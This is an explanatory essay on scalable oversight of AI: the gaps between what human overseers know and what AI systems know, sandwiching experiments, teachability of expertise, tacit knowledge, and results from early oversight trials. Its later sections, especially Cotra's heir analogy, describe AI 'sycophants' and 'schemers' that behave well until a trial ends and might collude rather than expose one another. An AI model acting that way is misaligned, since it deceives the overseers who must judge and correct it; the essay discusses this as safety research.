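# Teachable Expertise Gaps and Gaps No Human Can Close in AI Oversight

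## Novices, experts and the comparison with superhuman AI

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for supervision methods that still work when AI systems outperform their supervisors. Much of that supervision happens during training. Developers of large language models (programs that learn to produce text from huge collections of writing) have people rate or compare a model's answers, then adjust the model towards answers that score well. If the raters cannot tell a sound answer from one that merely reads well, the training rewards whatever reads well. The overseer is the person or weaker model that judges the answers. The gap is the knowledge or ability on a task that the stronger system has and the overseer lacks.

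Dario Amodei and colleagues made an early use of the term in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), where they applied it to a simpler difficulty, a shortage of time. Their example is an agent that cleans an office. Its designers want it to maximise how happy the user would be with the result after inspecting it in detail for a few hours. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so the designers rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and an agent that sweeps the dirt under a cabinet then scores well. The user is competent to judge the work and would catch the fault if she had enough time. The remedies that Amodei and colleagues discuss are therefore ways to make limited time go further, for instance by combining a few careful judgements with many quick ones.

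Six years later, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) treated the difficulty as a lack of knowledge rather than a lack of time. The paper, written mostly by researchers at the AI developer Anthropic, addresses how to supervise systems that may "outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". Extra time does not help a person who does not know what to look for, unless she spends it learning.

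Both problems are real. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) compare the two definitions and argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before any of it exceeds what an expert could understand. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and they know of no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. They may well be right about which problem will arrive first, but a laboratory can deal with a backlog by hiring reviewers, checking samples or slowing down, and none of those measures supplies knowledge that every reviewer lacks.

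### An experiment that needs an answer key

The timing of research on the knowledge problem is awkward. While people can still check a system's work directly, elaborate oversight procedures are often unnecessary and cumbersome, according to Bowman and colleagues, and testing them proves little. Once a system surpasses the best humans, the procedures have a purpose, but nobody can check the results. An overseer who was confidently wrong would look much like one who had succeeded, even to herself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists giving weaker overseers more computing power and having several highly capable systems debate one another as common themes, but cautions that these might not scale to superhuman systems.

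Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a way around this in 2021. The problem arises whenever a model is better at a task than the people supervising it, even if other people are better than the model. Researchers can therefore pick a task on which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another, and look for a method that lets the weaker group supervise it as well as the stronger group would. Cotra called this sandwiching, because the model's ability sits between those of the two groups. She suggested, among other things, that people who cannot program try to train a coding model, and that people fluent in only one language try to train a translator. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on oversight protocols, notes that work by Irving and Askell anticipated the idea in 2019. Nobody had yet tried Cotra's version when Bowman and colleagues wrote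 it up as a full experimental design.

Bowman and colleagues take from Cotra the example of getting medical advice from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 had memorised far more medical research than any one clinician, but also a great deal of outdated or debunked research and uninformed social media chatter. It did not consistently draw on the good research, so it might answer a question about a symptom as a random internet user would. Bowman and colleagues ask whether a group of people with no medical training could get it to give only appropriate advice, without consulting a clinician or opening a medical book. The group might begin by asking the same question in many different ways and accepting only answers that stay the same and come with consistent, reasonable-sounding evidence. They do not claim that this would always work, and it could fail on mistakes that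 are widespread online, since the model would repeat those consistently too. When the group is satisfied, clinicians examine the advice.

Three parties take part in any such experiment. The non-experts understand what the task is and want it done well, but they lack some skill or knowledge they would need to do it or to check a model's attempt. The model has most or all of the necessary skill but does not reliably apply it. The experts can judge the result and will do so in good faith. Bowman and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if a small or moderate intervention, such as further training on a modest number of good examples, makes it perform well, since this suggests that the model already had most of the skill. They call a capable model misaligned on a task if it performs poorly when someone simply asks it to do the task.

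The work then proceeds in two nested loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try to align the model, examine its behavior, and try again until they believe they have succeeded. The experts then compare the model with one they have carefully supervised themselves. In the outer loop, the researchers use the experts' findings to revise the oversight method, then run the inner loop again. They end by judging whether any method of the type under study is good enough and, if none is, how often it fails and how much harm its failures would do. They hope to find a method reliable enough that the non-experts succeed in the inner loop on the first attempt, without feedback from the outer loop, across many tasks and with increasingly capable models.

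*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses this design, with the same three roles, and measures a method by the difference between the alignment non-experts achieve with it and the alignment experts achieve. Its non-experts are users who want a piece of software but cannot fully specify what they want or reliably verify what they get.

### The judge who will not exist

A sandwiching experiment is a scale model, and its value depends on how well its parts correspond to the situation that worries researchers.

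| In the experiment | In the situation it stands for |
|---|---|
| Non-experts, who cannot do or check the task unaided | All of humanity |
| A model that beats the non-experts but not the experts | A model that beats everyone |
| Experts, who grade the result at the end | Nobody |
| A rule against expert help | Nobody to ask |
| An outer loop, in which researchers learn from failures | Damage in the world, or errors that no one notices |

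The novice is in much the same position as people supervising a superhuman system would be. Bowman and colleagues describe participants who have plenty of tools, including a capable AI system that they cannot trust, but no straightforward way to be certain that any decision they make is correct. The expert is a deliberate departure from that situation, included so that researchers can catch mistakes before they have consequences.

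In practice, human expertise may run out gradually. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) starts from the observation that experts specialise more narrowly as tasks get harder, so there may be no single person who can answer a question that spans several specialities. A cardiologist, for example, might still be able to say that one of the proposed answers is wrong. Even such weak judgements carry usable information. Suppose each question has four options and a specialist strikes out one of the three wrong ones at random. The specialist never strikes out a model's answer when it is correct, but does so a third of the time when it is wrong. If specialists strike out 10% of a model's answers, then about 30% of its answers are wrong, and nobody has to know the right answers to work this out. Real specialists strike out answers within their own field rather than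 at random. They also still have to know that an answer is wrong, so the approach reduces the expertise each judge needs but does not eliminate it.

### What the ban on expert help imitates

The non-experts may use no help or input from the experts, and Bowman and colleagues extend the ban to "preexisting written materials". In the medical case, a volunteer may not call a doctor or consult a textbook, since a textbook also contains doctors' knowledge. Cotra similarly asked that the researchers' procedure not rely on their own understanding of the subject in ways that would not carry over to other subjects. These restrictions leave the volunteer without expert help in judging the model, just as people would be with a system that surpassed the best human specialists. Without the restrictions, the exercise would become ordinary quality control, in which people who know the answer correct a system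 that does not give it.

The rule is hard to keep. In the first trial by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a chat model scored higher than both the model alone and themselves unaided, but they saw the correct answer after each question. The researchers showed the answers so that participants could learn which ways of questioning the model worked, and acknowledged that this removed a main difficulty, recognising for oneself when a method is reliable enough to use. The outer loop raises a subtler version of the same problem. Each time experts report a failure and researchers revise the method, some expert knowledge enters the method, even though no participant ever meets an expert. Success at the first attempt on a fresh task is therefore much stronger evidence than success after many rounds.

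No rule can shut off the expert help that is already inside the model. GPT-3 learned medicine from text that people wrote, much of it by clinicians and some of it meant to explain medicine to laypeople. A volunteer who isn't allowed to open a textbook can still ask the model what a beta blocker is and get something close to the textbook's explanation. The model uses terms that doctors coined and arguments that doctors have already found persuasive or learned to distrust. A system that had discovered something no human knew would have no existing explanation to draw on. It would have to produce the first one, possibly in new terms, and a medical sandwiching experiment gives little indication of how that would go.

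### Why not Go?

Cotra considered avoiding the problem by studying a system that already surpasses every human at something, but set the idea aside because the system she considered needs no human judgment in training. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It plays better than any person and, Cotra thought, probably makes moves that even top players could not reliably recognise as good. But the rules of Go determine who wins, and that result is enough to train the program to its full strength. A method for helping humans judge moves would therefore add nothing to the training.

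She wanted tasks with no such signal, which she called fuzzy: giving health advice, summarising a text and writing a story. Nobody can write a formula for good advice, so training has to rely on human judgement, with all its weaknesses.

In 2021, the AI systems that surpassed all humans did so in games and other domains with a clear measure of success, while the best humans were still ahead on fuzzy tasks. Cotra therefore could not study a system that no human could match on a task that needed human judgement. Sandwiching keeps the need for human judgement but uses a system that some humans can still match, so anything a novice lacks in such an experiment is, by construction, something that another person has. Cotra expected methods that worked in this setting to have a good chance of continuing to work beyond the best humans.

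### Closing a gap and bridging one

Whether that matters depends partly on how the novice succeeds. Suppose a shopkeeper in Leeds who reads no Japanese uses a translation program to write a letter of complaint to a supplier in Osaka. She could close the gap in her knowledge by spending some years learning Japanese and then reading the letter herself. Or she could bridge the gap by giving the Japanese text, without her original, to a different translation program and reading the English that comes back. If her letter demanded a replacement and the returned one demands a refund, she knows that something has gone wrong. She can reach a fairly reliable judgement this way while still knowing no Japanese. But this check would probably not reveal that the letter was insultingly blunt by Japanese standards, and it might miss a mistake that both programs had learned from the same faulty examples.

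Sandwiching does not separate these two routes, because the experts grade the model's final behavior, not what the novices have learned. One group of volunteers might use GPT-3 as a tutor, questioning it about drug interactions until they understood the subject well enough to spot bad advice. Another might learn nothing about drugs and use cross-questioning to filter out inconsistent answers, yet clinicians could give both groups the same mark.

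The two successes would support different conclusions about superhuman systems. The volunteers who learned some pharmacology could do so because people had already worked it out and made it teachable. If the subject had been beyond every human, they might have had nothing to learn from. Cross-questioning depends less on prior human understanding of the subject, although it may still depend on the human writing behind the model's answers. A novice who may not consult experts cannot tell a fact every cardiologist knows from one nobody knows, because both are equally out of her reach. The design leaves open whether the lessons drawn from her performance depend on other humans having the knowledge she lacks.

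## What makes a gap teachable

A gap is teachable if instruction or practice would close it within a stated limit on time and effort. The term means very little without that limit, because the volunteers in a medical sandwiching experiment could in principle go to medical school, and some would become good doctors, but the experiment ends years before any of them would qualify. In an afternoon, they could perhaps learn why people who take blood thinners should usually avoid aspirin. How much an overseer can learn in the time available depends on what kind of thing she lacks.

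### Facts, skills and concepts

An information gap exists when one party has seen facts or documents that the other has not. For example, a model might advise a patient against a common painkiller because it has read blood tests showing that his kidneys are failing, while the volunteer checking the advice has not read them. Giving her the test results can close the gap, as long as she can interpret them.

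A skill gap persists even when both parties have the same information. A radiologist and a volunteer look at the same X-ray, and the radiologist sees a tumour where the volunteer sees a grey smudge, because the radiologist has trained perception. In other cases, one party knows a method the other doesn't, such as how to calculate a dose, or does more search. A chess program, for example, examines millions of continuations from a board that its human opponent can see just as well.

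A person has a concept gap when she lacks the categories needed to understand a piece of knowledge, so nobody can yet state it in her terms. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), a study of how physicists learn from other laboratories, quotes the philosopher Peter Winch's comparison between a biochemist who discovers a new germ and whoever first introduced the concept of a germ into medicine. The biochemist adds a fact to a subject whose practitioners already think in terms of germs. The introduction of the concept gave doctors a different way of looking at the causes of disease, with new methods of diagnosis and new questions to ask. A physician from before that change could read that a wound contained an unfamiliar species of bacterium and learn almost nothing, because someone would first have to explain every useful word in the sentence.

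Concepts can also take much longer to acquire than the lessons that rely on them. Collins notes that a man could sensibly say Mr Jones taught him to solve equations in the third week of January 1947, but not that Mr Jones taught him to use symbols that week. A teacher can state the rule "change side, change sign" in seconds, but the pupil must already understand that x means the same in chalk as in ink, and that it may stand for something else in the next equation. An overseer with a concept gap may not realise that there is anything to ask, whereas one with an information gap usually knows what to ask for.

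### Four questions to ask of any gap

The kind of gap limits which remedies can work, but it doesn't settle whether the overseer can do her job. For that, four questions are useful:

1. What exactly is missing?
2. By which route could the overseer get it, or get round it?
3. How much time, money and error can she afford?
4. Does she have to produce the answer, understand it, or only judge it?

The main ways to overcome a gap are looking something up, having someone explain it, practising, pooling knowledge with other people, and using a tool. Which of these works depends on what is missing. A hospital can send the volunteer a missing blood test, but she would need practice to learn to spot tumours. Pooling helps when a question spans several specialities and each specialist can rule out some of the proposed answers. Pooling and tools often lead to the right answer without closing the gap.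 For example, a volunteer with a dose calculator gets the right dose but still doesn't know the formula.

The budget includes error because the last few points of accuracy can take far more effort to gain than all the rest. Someone who learns to be right nine times out of ten may have closed the gap for one purpose but not for another.

The fourth question matters most for oversight, because someone who can't do a task may still be able to supervise it. Many people who can't bake a croissant can tell when one is burnt, and mathematicians can accept a proof that a computer has checked line by line even if none of them understands it. But the croissant is an easy case because anyone can smell the fault. Bad medical advice is harder to catch, since it may read exactly like good advice.

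### How many examples a lesson takes

Computer scientists have a way to measure how hard something is to teach. In the setting of Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, a concept is a rule that sorts a collection of things into yes and no. The learner begins with a set of candidate concepts, one of which is right. The teacher knows which one. She shows the learner labelled examples, and the learner strikes out every candidate that gets an example wrong. The lesson is complete when a single candidate remains. The teaching dimension of a set of candidates is the number of examples in the shortest possible lesson for whichever candidate is hardest to teach. For a set of candidates C,

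td(C) = max over c in C of ( min over L in Lessons(c) of |L| )

where Lessons(c) contains every lesson that leaves only c standing, and |L| is the number of examples in a lesson.

Goldman and Kearns require the lesson to work for any learner who rules out the candidates that the examples contradict. Otherwise a teacher and learner could agree beforehand on a code in which showing item 412 means "the answer is candidate 412", and one example would be enough to teach any answer.

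A learner has to find out which of 1,000 patients a clinic treats. The patients are lined up by blood pressure, lowest first, and she believes that the clinic treats everybody from some point in the line upwards. This gives her 1,001 candidate rules, including "everybody" and "nobody". If the teacher tells her that the clinic treats patient 612 but not patient 611, only one candidate remains. A single example is enough to teach "everybody" (the clinic treats patient 1) or "nobody" (it does not treat patient 1,000). No candidate needs more than two examples, so the teaching dimension is 2.

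Zhu (2012), in *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*, compares teaching with those two examples to learning alone. If the learner can choose patients and ask the clinic about each, she can roughly halve the candidate cut-offs with each question and finish in ten. If she only sees patients at random, her expected error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number she has seen, so she may still be unsure of the exact cut-off after several hundred. A teacher who knows the answer therefore saves a lot of work, but the learner can manage without one if she has a reliable source of true labels.

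Other simple rules are nearly as easy to teach. If the clinic treats an unbroken stretch of the line, such as patients 300 to 650, four examples are enough: patients 299, 300, 650 and 651. If a diagnosis requires three particular signs out of a possible 50, the learner starts with more than a quadrillion candidate combinations, but four examples are still enough. The teacher shows one patient who has only those three signs and has the disease, then three patients who each lack one of the signs and do not have it.

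It is very different if the clinic might treat any subset of the 1,000 patients. However many the learner has seen, the next one might or might not be treated, since two of her remaining candidate subsets always differ on that patient alone. The teacher has to go through all 1,000, because the learner can't predict the answer for any patient she hasn't been told about.

The number of candidates does not explain the contrast. A learner who believes that the clinic treats either exactly one patient or nobody also has 1,001 candidates, as many as with the cut-offs. The teacher needs only one example if the clinic treats patient 88, but all 1,000 if it treats nobody, because any patient she leaves out might be the one it treats. Removing "nobody" from the candidates reduces the teaching dimension from 1,000 to 1. Goldman and Kearns prove that whenever a set of candidates is as hard to teach as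 this, removing a single candidate makes the rest teachable with one example each. Similarly, an overseer who wants to be sure that none of a system's 1,000 actions was harmful has to check all of them, while anyone who wants to prove that one was harmful needs only that action.

Now suppose the clinic treats the 50 patients with the lowest blood pressure as well as everyone from patient 612 up, and the learner who considers only cut-offs has to learn this rule. After seeing patients 611 and 612, she settles on a cut-off at 612 and is confidently wrong about the first 50. If she also sees patient 1, she has no candidates left. She then knows something is wrong, but no number of further examples can teach her the right rule, because examples only remove candidates and that rule was never on her list. This is the simplest form of a concept gap, and to close it somebody has to add to the list.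 People do add to their lists, through explanation, analogy and long puzzlement, but the teaching dimension doesn't measure how much effort that takes.

It also leaves out the chance that the learner forgets or misapplies an example. The teacher may struggle to plan the lesson too, since Goldman and Kearns show that finding the shortest one is, in general, computationally intractable. The most important assumption for oversight is that the labels are true. If only an AI system knows a concept, it has to be the teacher, and one false label is enough to make the learner rule out the right answer.

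A learner also has to be able to read what she is given. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) measures how much information a reader with limited computing power can extract from a text. Its example is an encrypted message about an enemy's plans. Suppose the message reveals whether the attack will come on Monday or Tuesday, which are equally likely. Under Claude Shannon's standard theory of information, the encrypted message contains one bit about the date, since unlimited computing would decipher it. The paper instead defines usable information as H(Y) − H(Y | X), where H(Y) is the reader's uncertainty about the answer Y before she sees the text X and H(Y | X) is her uncertainty afterwards, given only the prediction methods available to her. A reader who cannot break the code guesses at even odds before and after, so she gets 1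 − 1 = 0 bits. Once someone deciphers the message, she gets 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Processing a text can therefore create usable information, although it can never create information in Shannon's sense. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) adds that the amount of usable information depends on the learner's built-in biases as well as on the range of patterns she can represent. An overseer with access to every file a system has read may thus nominally have no information gap and still be unable to use what she has.

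### The laser nobody could build from the journals

Collins, a sociologist, tested something close to the assumption that whatever an expert knows is already written down, so that a novice mainly needs to read it. He traced how British physicists learned to build a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one early in 1968 and announced it in 1970, after two years of official secrecy. The laser cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their staff and later visited the five North American laboratories involved in passing the technique to Britain.

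Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and there was a considerable literature by then. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned people with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with them. On two occasions, people told Collins of failed attempts to learn from a go-between who knew all the details but had never built one. Collins mapped twelve transfers of knowledge between laboratories, four of which involved a person moving for a long period.

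Secrecy explains some of this. One physicist admitted that he always told visitors the truth, but not the whole truth. But the successful builders also left out details because they didn't know those details mattered. One laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which everyone at the time thought insignificant. Another laboratory supplied equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One group of recipients found the machining impossibly difficult, but a second British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked well. One builder could produce a laser without understanding how it worked, and told Collins that he had four theories that contradicted each other.

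Collins describes another such detail in the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. A builder with only a circuit diagram would naturally stand the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead to the top electrode would then be too long, and its inductance too high, for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory would have seen a metal framework holding the capacitor up near the electrode.

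The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea that scientists have tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) defines it as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on by personal contact but have not put, or cannot put, into formulae, diagrams or verbal instructions, and distinguishes five kinds.

| Kind of tacit knowledge | What keeps it out of the written account | What can bring it to a learner |
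|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert guards the trick, or the journal has no room for it | A visit to the laboratory |
| Mismatched salience | Expert and learner attend to different variables, so neither raises the one that matters | Watching each other work |
| Ostensive | Words and pictures cannot convey it, but pointing or touching can | A demonstration |
| Unrecognised | The expert does something important without realising that it is important | Copying the habit, or better science that reveals why it matters |
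| Uncognised or uncognisable | People do it without knowing how, as when they speak their own language | Apprenticeship and unconscious imitation |

Most of the laser builders' knowledge was therefore teachable, through visits rather than reading. Tacit knowledge can also become less important when someone builds it into a machine that others can use. By the time Collins wrote, two Canadian firms were manufacturing TEA lasers, and one British laboratory had bought one after failing to build its own.

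The study has limits as evidence about expertise in general. Collins himself says the case was probably unusually suitable for making his point, because the field was new and much of the skill took the form of visible hardware. No one ran an experiment comparing laboratories given the journals with laboratories given a visit. Competition between universities also kept laboratories from publishing a good deal that they could have written down. A later article gave much more detail, including scale drawings and even manufacturers' part numbers, but the American laboratory that set out to follow it began by telephoning its authors to check the tolerances.

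The finding complicates sandwiching experiments, whose designers assume that a language model has most of the skill the task requires. A model that learned a subject from text may lack knowledge that practitioners never wrote down. The novices who supervise the model could not get this knowledge from it, however skillfully they questioned it, and only the experts who grade the result would have it.

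Collins's later paper, on sapphire, shows that people can judge a result before they can produce it. For about 20 years, a team at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals could keep vibrating for an extraordinarily long time. Physicists measure this with a quality factor, and the Russians claimed figures of up to 400 million at room temperature. Researchers in Western laboratories could not get beyond about 50 million, and some did not believe the Russians. In the summer of 1998, a team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Russians then worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high reading, but the Glasgow physicists came home from Moscow convinced because they had seen how carefully the Russians worked. They stayed convinced even after they tried 20 ways of suspending a Russian crystal, got no higher than about 20 million, and then heard from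 their visitor that the crystal was not as good as he had said. In June 1999, with his help, they measured more than 100 million.

They were right, and they also had a sound technical reason for confidence, since stray energy losses can easily make a reading too low, but hardly anything makes one too high by accident. Collins notes, though, that cheating would have been very easy. The physicists relied heavily on their impression of a colleague's honesty after a week at the same bench. That is a reasonable way to judge a fellow experimenter but a poor way to judge an AI system, which might have learned to give exactly the impression its overseers find reassuring.

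### One minute against years of practice

Commercial hatcheries want to separate male chicks from female ones on the day they hatch, to avoid wasting feed on males, which will never lay eggs. At that age the sexes look alike except for the bead, a structure about the size of a pinhead that a sexer exposes by gently squeezing the chick's vent. Professionals sort about 1,000 chicks an hour and look at each for less than a second. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that they claim in many cases to have no idea how they decide, so their expertise should be among the hardest to explain.

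Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to explain how experts tell male chicks from females. Biederman had studied a published set of 18 photographs of chicks' vents on and off for almost two decades without working it out. He and Shiffrar then interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the critical area in each photograph. Once they knew where to look, they saw that the bead there was rounded outwards in males and flat or hollow in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch.

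They put this on a single instruction sheet that took about a minute to read, and tested it on students and faculty with no experience of chicks. The 36 volunteers first sorted the 18 photographs unaided and got 60.5% right, where guessing would give 50%. Those who then read the sheet got 84% right on a second attempt. A comparison group of 16 tried again without instructions and fell from 59% to 54.1%. Five professionals, who averaged more than 24 years in the job, scored 72% on the same photographs.

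After instruction, the volunteers also largely found the same photographs difficult as the professionals did. The correlation between the two groups' results across the photographs rose from 0.21 to 0.82. The volunteers had apparently learned to use the same cue as the professionals.

The experiment does not show that a minute of instruction can replace a career. The photographs came from a catalogue of rare and difficult types, and the professionals, who had never worked from pictures, could not press on the bead to see how it changed shape. All five professionals misjudged one photograph because its angle made a hollow bead look rounded. Biederman and Shiffrar also worked out their rule from the same 18 photographs they used in the test, which may have made the rule look more accurate than it is. And the volunteers never had to handle a live chick, which takes dexterity that written instructions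 can't teach.

The professionals said that they had taken an average of 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy on live birds and between two and six years to reach their best, which averaged 99.4%. Much of that time went on rare types, some of which a sexer might not meet for months. At one hatchery in the 1960s, the difference between 90% and 99% accuracy determined whether a sexer made or lost money. The hatchery paid one cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer had to be right more than 97.2% of the time to earn anything. A trainee who had reached 95% after 2.4 months would have lost money. Biederman and Shiffrar estimate that their instructed volunteers would have scored 89.8% if the photographs had reflected how common each type is. If the volunteers could have matched that score with live birds, they would have owed the hatchery about $27 for every 1,000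 chicks, while a professional at 99.4% would have earned nearly $8.

So a minute of instruction was enough to do far better than chance, but it took much longer to reach a professional standard. Biederman and Shiffrar suspected that some of the years of training were unnecessary. None of the professionals remembered seeing a simple diagram during training, and an album of the rare types might have saved them much of the time they spent waiting to encounter those types. Experienced people had the knowledge, but nobody had put it in the form beginners could use most quickly.

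### Unknown, too long to learn, and out of reach

People had kept chickens for centuries before Japanese researchers discovered, in the late 1920s, how to tell the sex of a day-old chick by sight. Anyone could have learned the method earlier, but nobody had discovered it. A similar gap between people and an AI system might close as soon as the system explained itself. Researchers have begun trying to teach chess grandmasters ideas taken from the program AlphaZero.

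Other things might be open to human understanding but take longer than a human life to learn. The clinic that treats an arbitrary subset of its patients is a simple example. At ten seconds per patient, a learner with a perfect memory could take in a list of 1,000 in under three hours. A list of a billion would take her more than 300 years without sleep, even though its entries are no harder to grasp. A thousand people could learn a million entries each in a little under a year of eight-hour days, and together they would know the whole list, which none of them could learn alone. Much human knowledge may already be spread across people in this way. Taber (2013), reviewing a later book by Collins, describes Collins's view that a significant part of tacit knowledge is located in society rather than in any one person. Pooling works for the clinic's list because each question concerns a single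 entry, so it would not work for a judgement that depended on holding all billion entries in mind at once.

The last possibility is knowledge that no human could acquire, however long they had, because it rests on concepts that no human mind can form. It is hard to see how anybody could establish that a given piece of knowledge is of this kind, since people's failure to learn it shows only that the lessons so far did not work. Biederman's two decades with the photographs would have looked like good evidence of an unlearnable skill until someone pointed at the bead one afternoon. In January 1934, Beeson wrote in *Chick Sexing* (Beeson, 1934) that most of the poultry farmers who sent him letters on the subject doubted they could ever master it. The first American schools for sexers opened the same year. It is much easier to show that something is learnable, because one successful pupil is enough.

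These distinctions affect what an overseer should try. If humans just haven't discovered the knowledge, she can ask for an explanation. If there is too much for one person to learn in a lifetime, she can divide it among colleagues. If it really is beyond human concepts, she can only hope to bridge the gap. But if she has to approve a system by Friday, knowledge that would take her ten years to learn is as unavailable to her as knowledge she could never learn.

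### The heir who grows up too late

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Cotra describes an overseer in that position. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company from her parents and has no trusted adult to guide her. She has to hire someone to run the company, manage her money and look after her. She gets no résumés or references, so she must choose using only interviews and work trials she comes up with herself. Some applicants sincerely want to help her. Others, whom Cotra calls sycophants, will do whatever pleases her in the short run, while those she calls schemers want the company for their own purposes.

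The child could ask each applicant to explain a plan for the company and choose the one that makes the most sense to her, but she does not know which plans are good. If she picks the person whose decisions are closest to her own, the company may be run as an eight-year-old would run it. She could also put several applicants in charge for a while and see who makes her happiest or puts the most money in her account, but a schemer will behave well until the trial is over. In Cotra's comparison, the child is a person training a powerful AI model, and the hiring process is the training, which selects a model by its outward performance.

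The child lacks ordinary skills. Millions of adults can read a balance sheet or spot a swindler, and in 15 years she will probably be able to do both, partly through lessons and partly through growing up. But she has to hire someone now, and Cotra writes that by the time she understands her mistake, she may well be penniless and powerless to reverse it. Her gap is teachable over 15 years, but not in the time she has before hiring.

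If the child could put off the decision until she was 23, she would have a good chance of getting it right. Delay would help human overseers in the same way wherever learning would close their gap. But humanity is worse placed in one respect, because the child will grow up whatever happens and gain a kind of competence that adults around her already have. Nobody has yet learned how to supervise a system that outperforms every human, and the systems may keep improving while people try.

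*High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a later essay on the same blog, Cold Takes, suggests a way to reduce what the child has to learn. She could have the applicants examine and criticise one another until she only has to check basic facts, such as whether an applicant's last company really went bankrupt, rather than understand corporate strategy. This would help if at least some applicants had a reason to expose the rest. Cotra reports that pessimists expect the opposite from powerful AI systems, because once the schemers among them are collectively stronger than people, they would do better by cooperating than by informing on each other.

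## What overseers lacked in the experiments so far

Oversight experiments need an overseer who knows less than the system she judges. Researchers have created this gap by asking questions outside her education, giving her too little time to read, hiding a text from her, or replacing her with a weaker AI model. These gaps differ, and a method that helps with one may not help with another.

### Exam questions and a five-minute story

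Bowman and colleagues used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions in their 2022 trial. MMLU draws largely on practice tests for school, university and professional exams, and many of its questions need specialised knowledge. QuALITY asks about short stories of about 5,000 words. A college-educated English speaker should be able to answer its questions after reading the story, which takes 15 to 30 minutes, so the trial gave participants only five minutes to scroll through it. The model had the whole text.

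The model was a chat assistant that knew a lot but often made mistakes. Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions with the assistant's help, then a different 100 with no help, not even a web search.

| Who answered | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed story questions (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
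| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

No experts took part. The 90% figure is a guess from the MMLU paper at what a committee of experts would score, and the 93.5% figure comes from earlier tests in which readers had no time limit.

One way to compare experiments is to divide the improvement that help brings by the improvement that expertise would bring:

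share of gap recovered = (assisted − unaided) / (expert − unaided)

On the exam questions, the assistant raised people's accuracy by 18.2 points out of a possible 32.8, closing 55% of the gap. On the stories, it closed 63% of the gap.

Participants found different ways to use the assistant on the two tasks. For the exam questions, they asked it to define terms and state individual facts before asking about the answer. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question and cleared the conversation between questions, so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. They learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic. For the stories, they asked for a quotation and then looked for it in the text. Even when the assistant only paraphrased, it often mentioned a distinctive term, such as "radium gun", that they could search for.

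The story readers could therefore check the assistant's claims against a source. People answering exam questions could only check whether its claims fit each other and what they already knew, so they sometimes believed false claims that it made confidently. With the assistant's help, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, more than their accuracy did. When the group's combined vote reached 99% confidence, the highest the scale allowed, it was right 81% of the time.

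### Two people who knew too much

The human scores in the table leave out two of the ten participants. Working without help, one person in each group did far better than the others, scoring 84% against 57% on the exam questions and 89% against 49% on the stories. Both also beat the model's best score. Bowman and colleagues could not fully rule out cheating, but they thought, from their other dealings with the two, that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. They dropped both because a sandwiching experiment needs people who lack something the model can supply.

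Removing these two strong participants was reasonable, but Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that it makes cases where the model's help achieves nothing harder to see. The two also scored far above everyone else's assisted average, and above even the assisted groups' combined votes of 78% and 86%. Anyone who wanted accurate answers would have done better to find these two people than to give the others an assistant, but that option exists only while somebody can do the task.

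Their scores also show that whether there is a gap depends on the person as well as the task. A five-minute limit on reading a 5,000-word story creates an information gap for most readers, but barely any for someone who can read 1,000 words a minute.

### Better answers without lasting lessons

Participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment saw the correct answer after each of 100 questions, so they could learn from their mistakes. Their accuracy with the assistant rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves, and three of the eight did not improve at all. They then answered the unaided questions, while anything they had learned was still fresh, and scored the 57% and 49% in the table.

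This looks like bridging. The participants gave much better answers while they had the assistant, but there is little sign that they became better informed. They also don't seem to have needed many rounds of feedback to learn how to question it.

But the evidence is weak. Eight people each answered 50 questions in each half, so the comparison is between two sets of 400 answers. At about 76% accuracy, chance would typically shift the difference between the halves by three points, so a true improvement of five points could easily have gone undetected. Bowman and colleagues also did not expect the answers to teach anything reusable, because the questions were so varied. Learning which nerve serves the thumb, for example, does not help with a question about contract law. And nobody measured how well the participants did unaided before they used the assistant.

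People may also have learned things that helped them with only one question, such as what a tort is. The flat scores between halves don't show whether a participant understood the assistant's definition or noticed only that the assistant consistently defended one option. To find out, researchers would have to take the assistant away and ask each participant to explain her answer.

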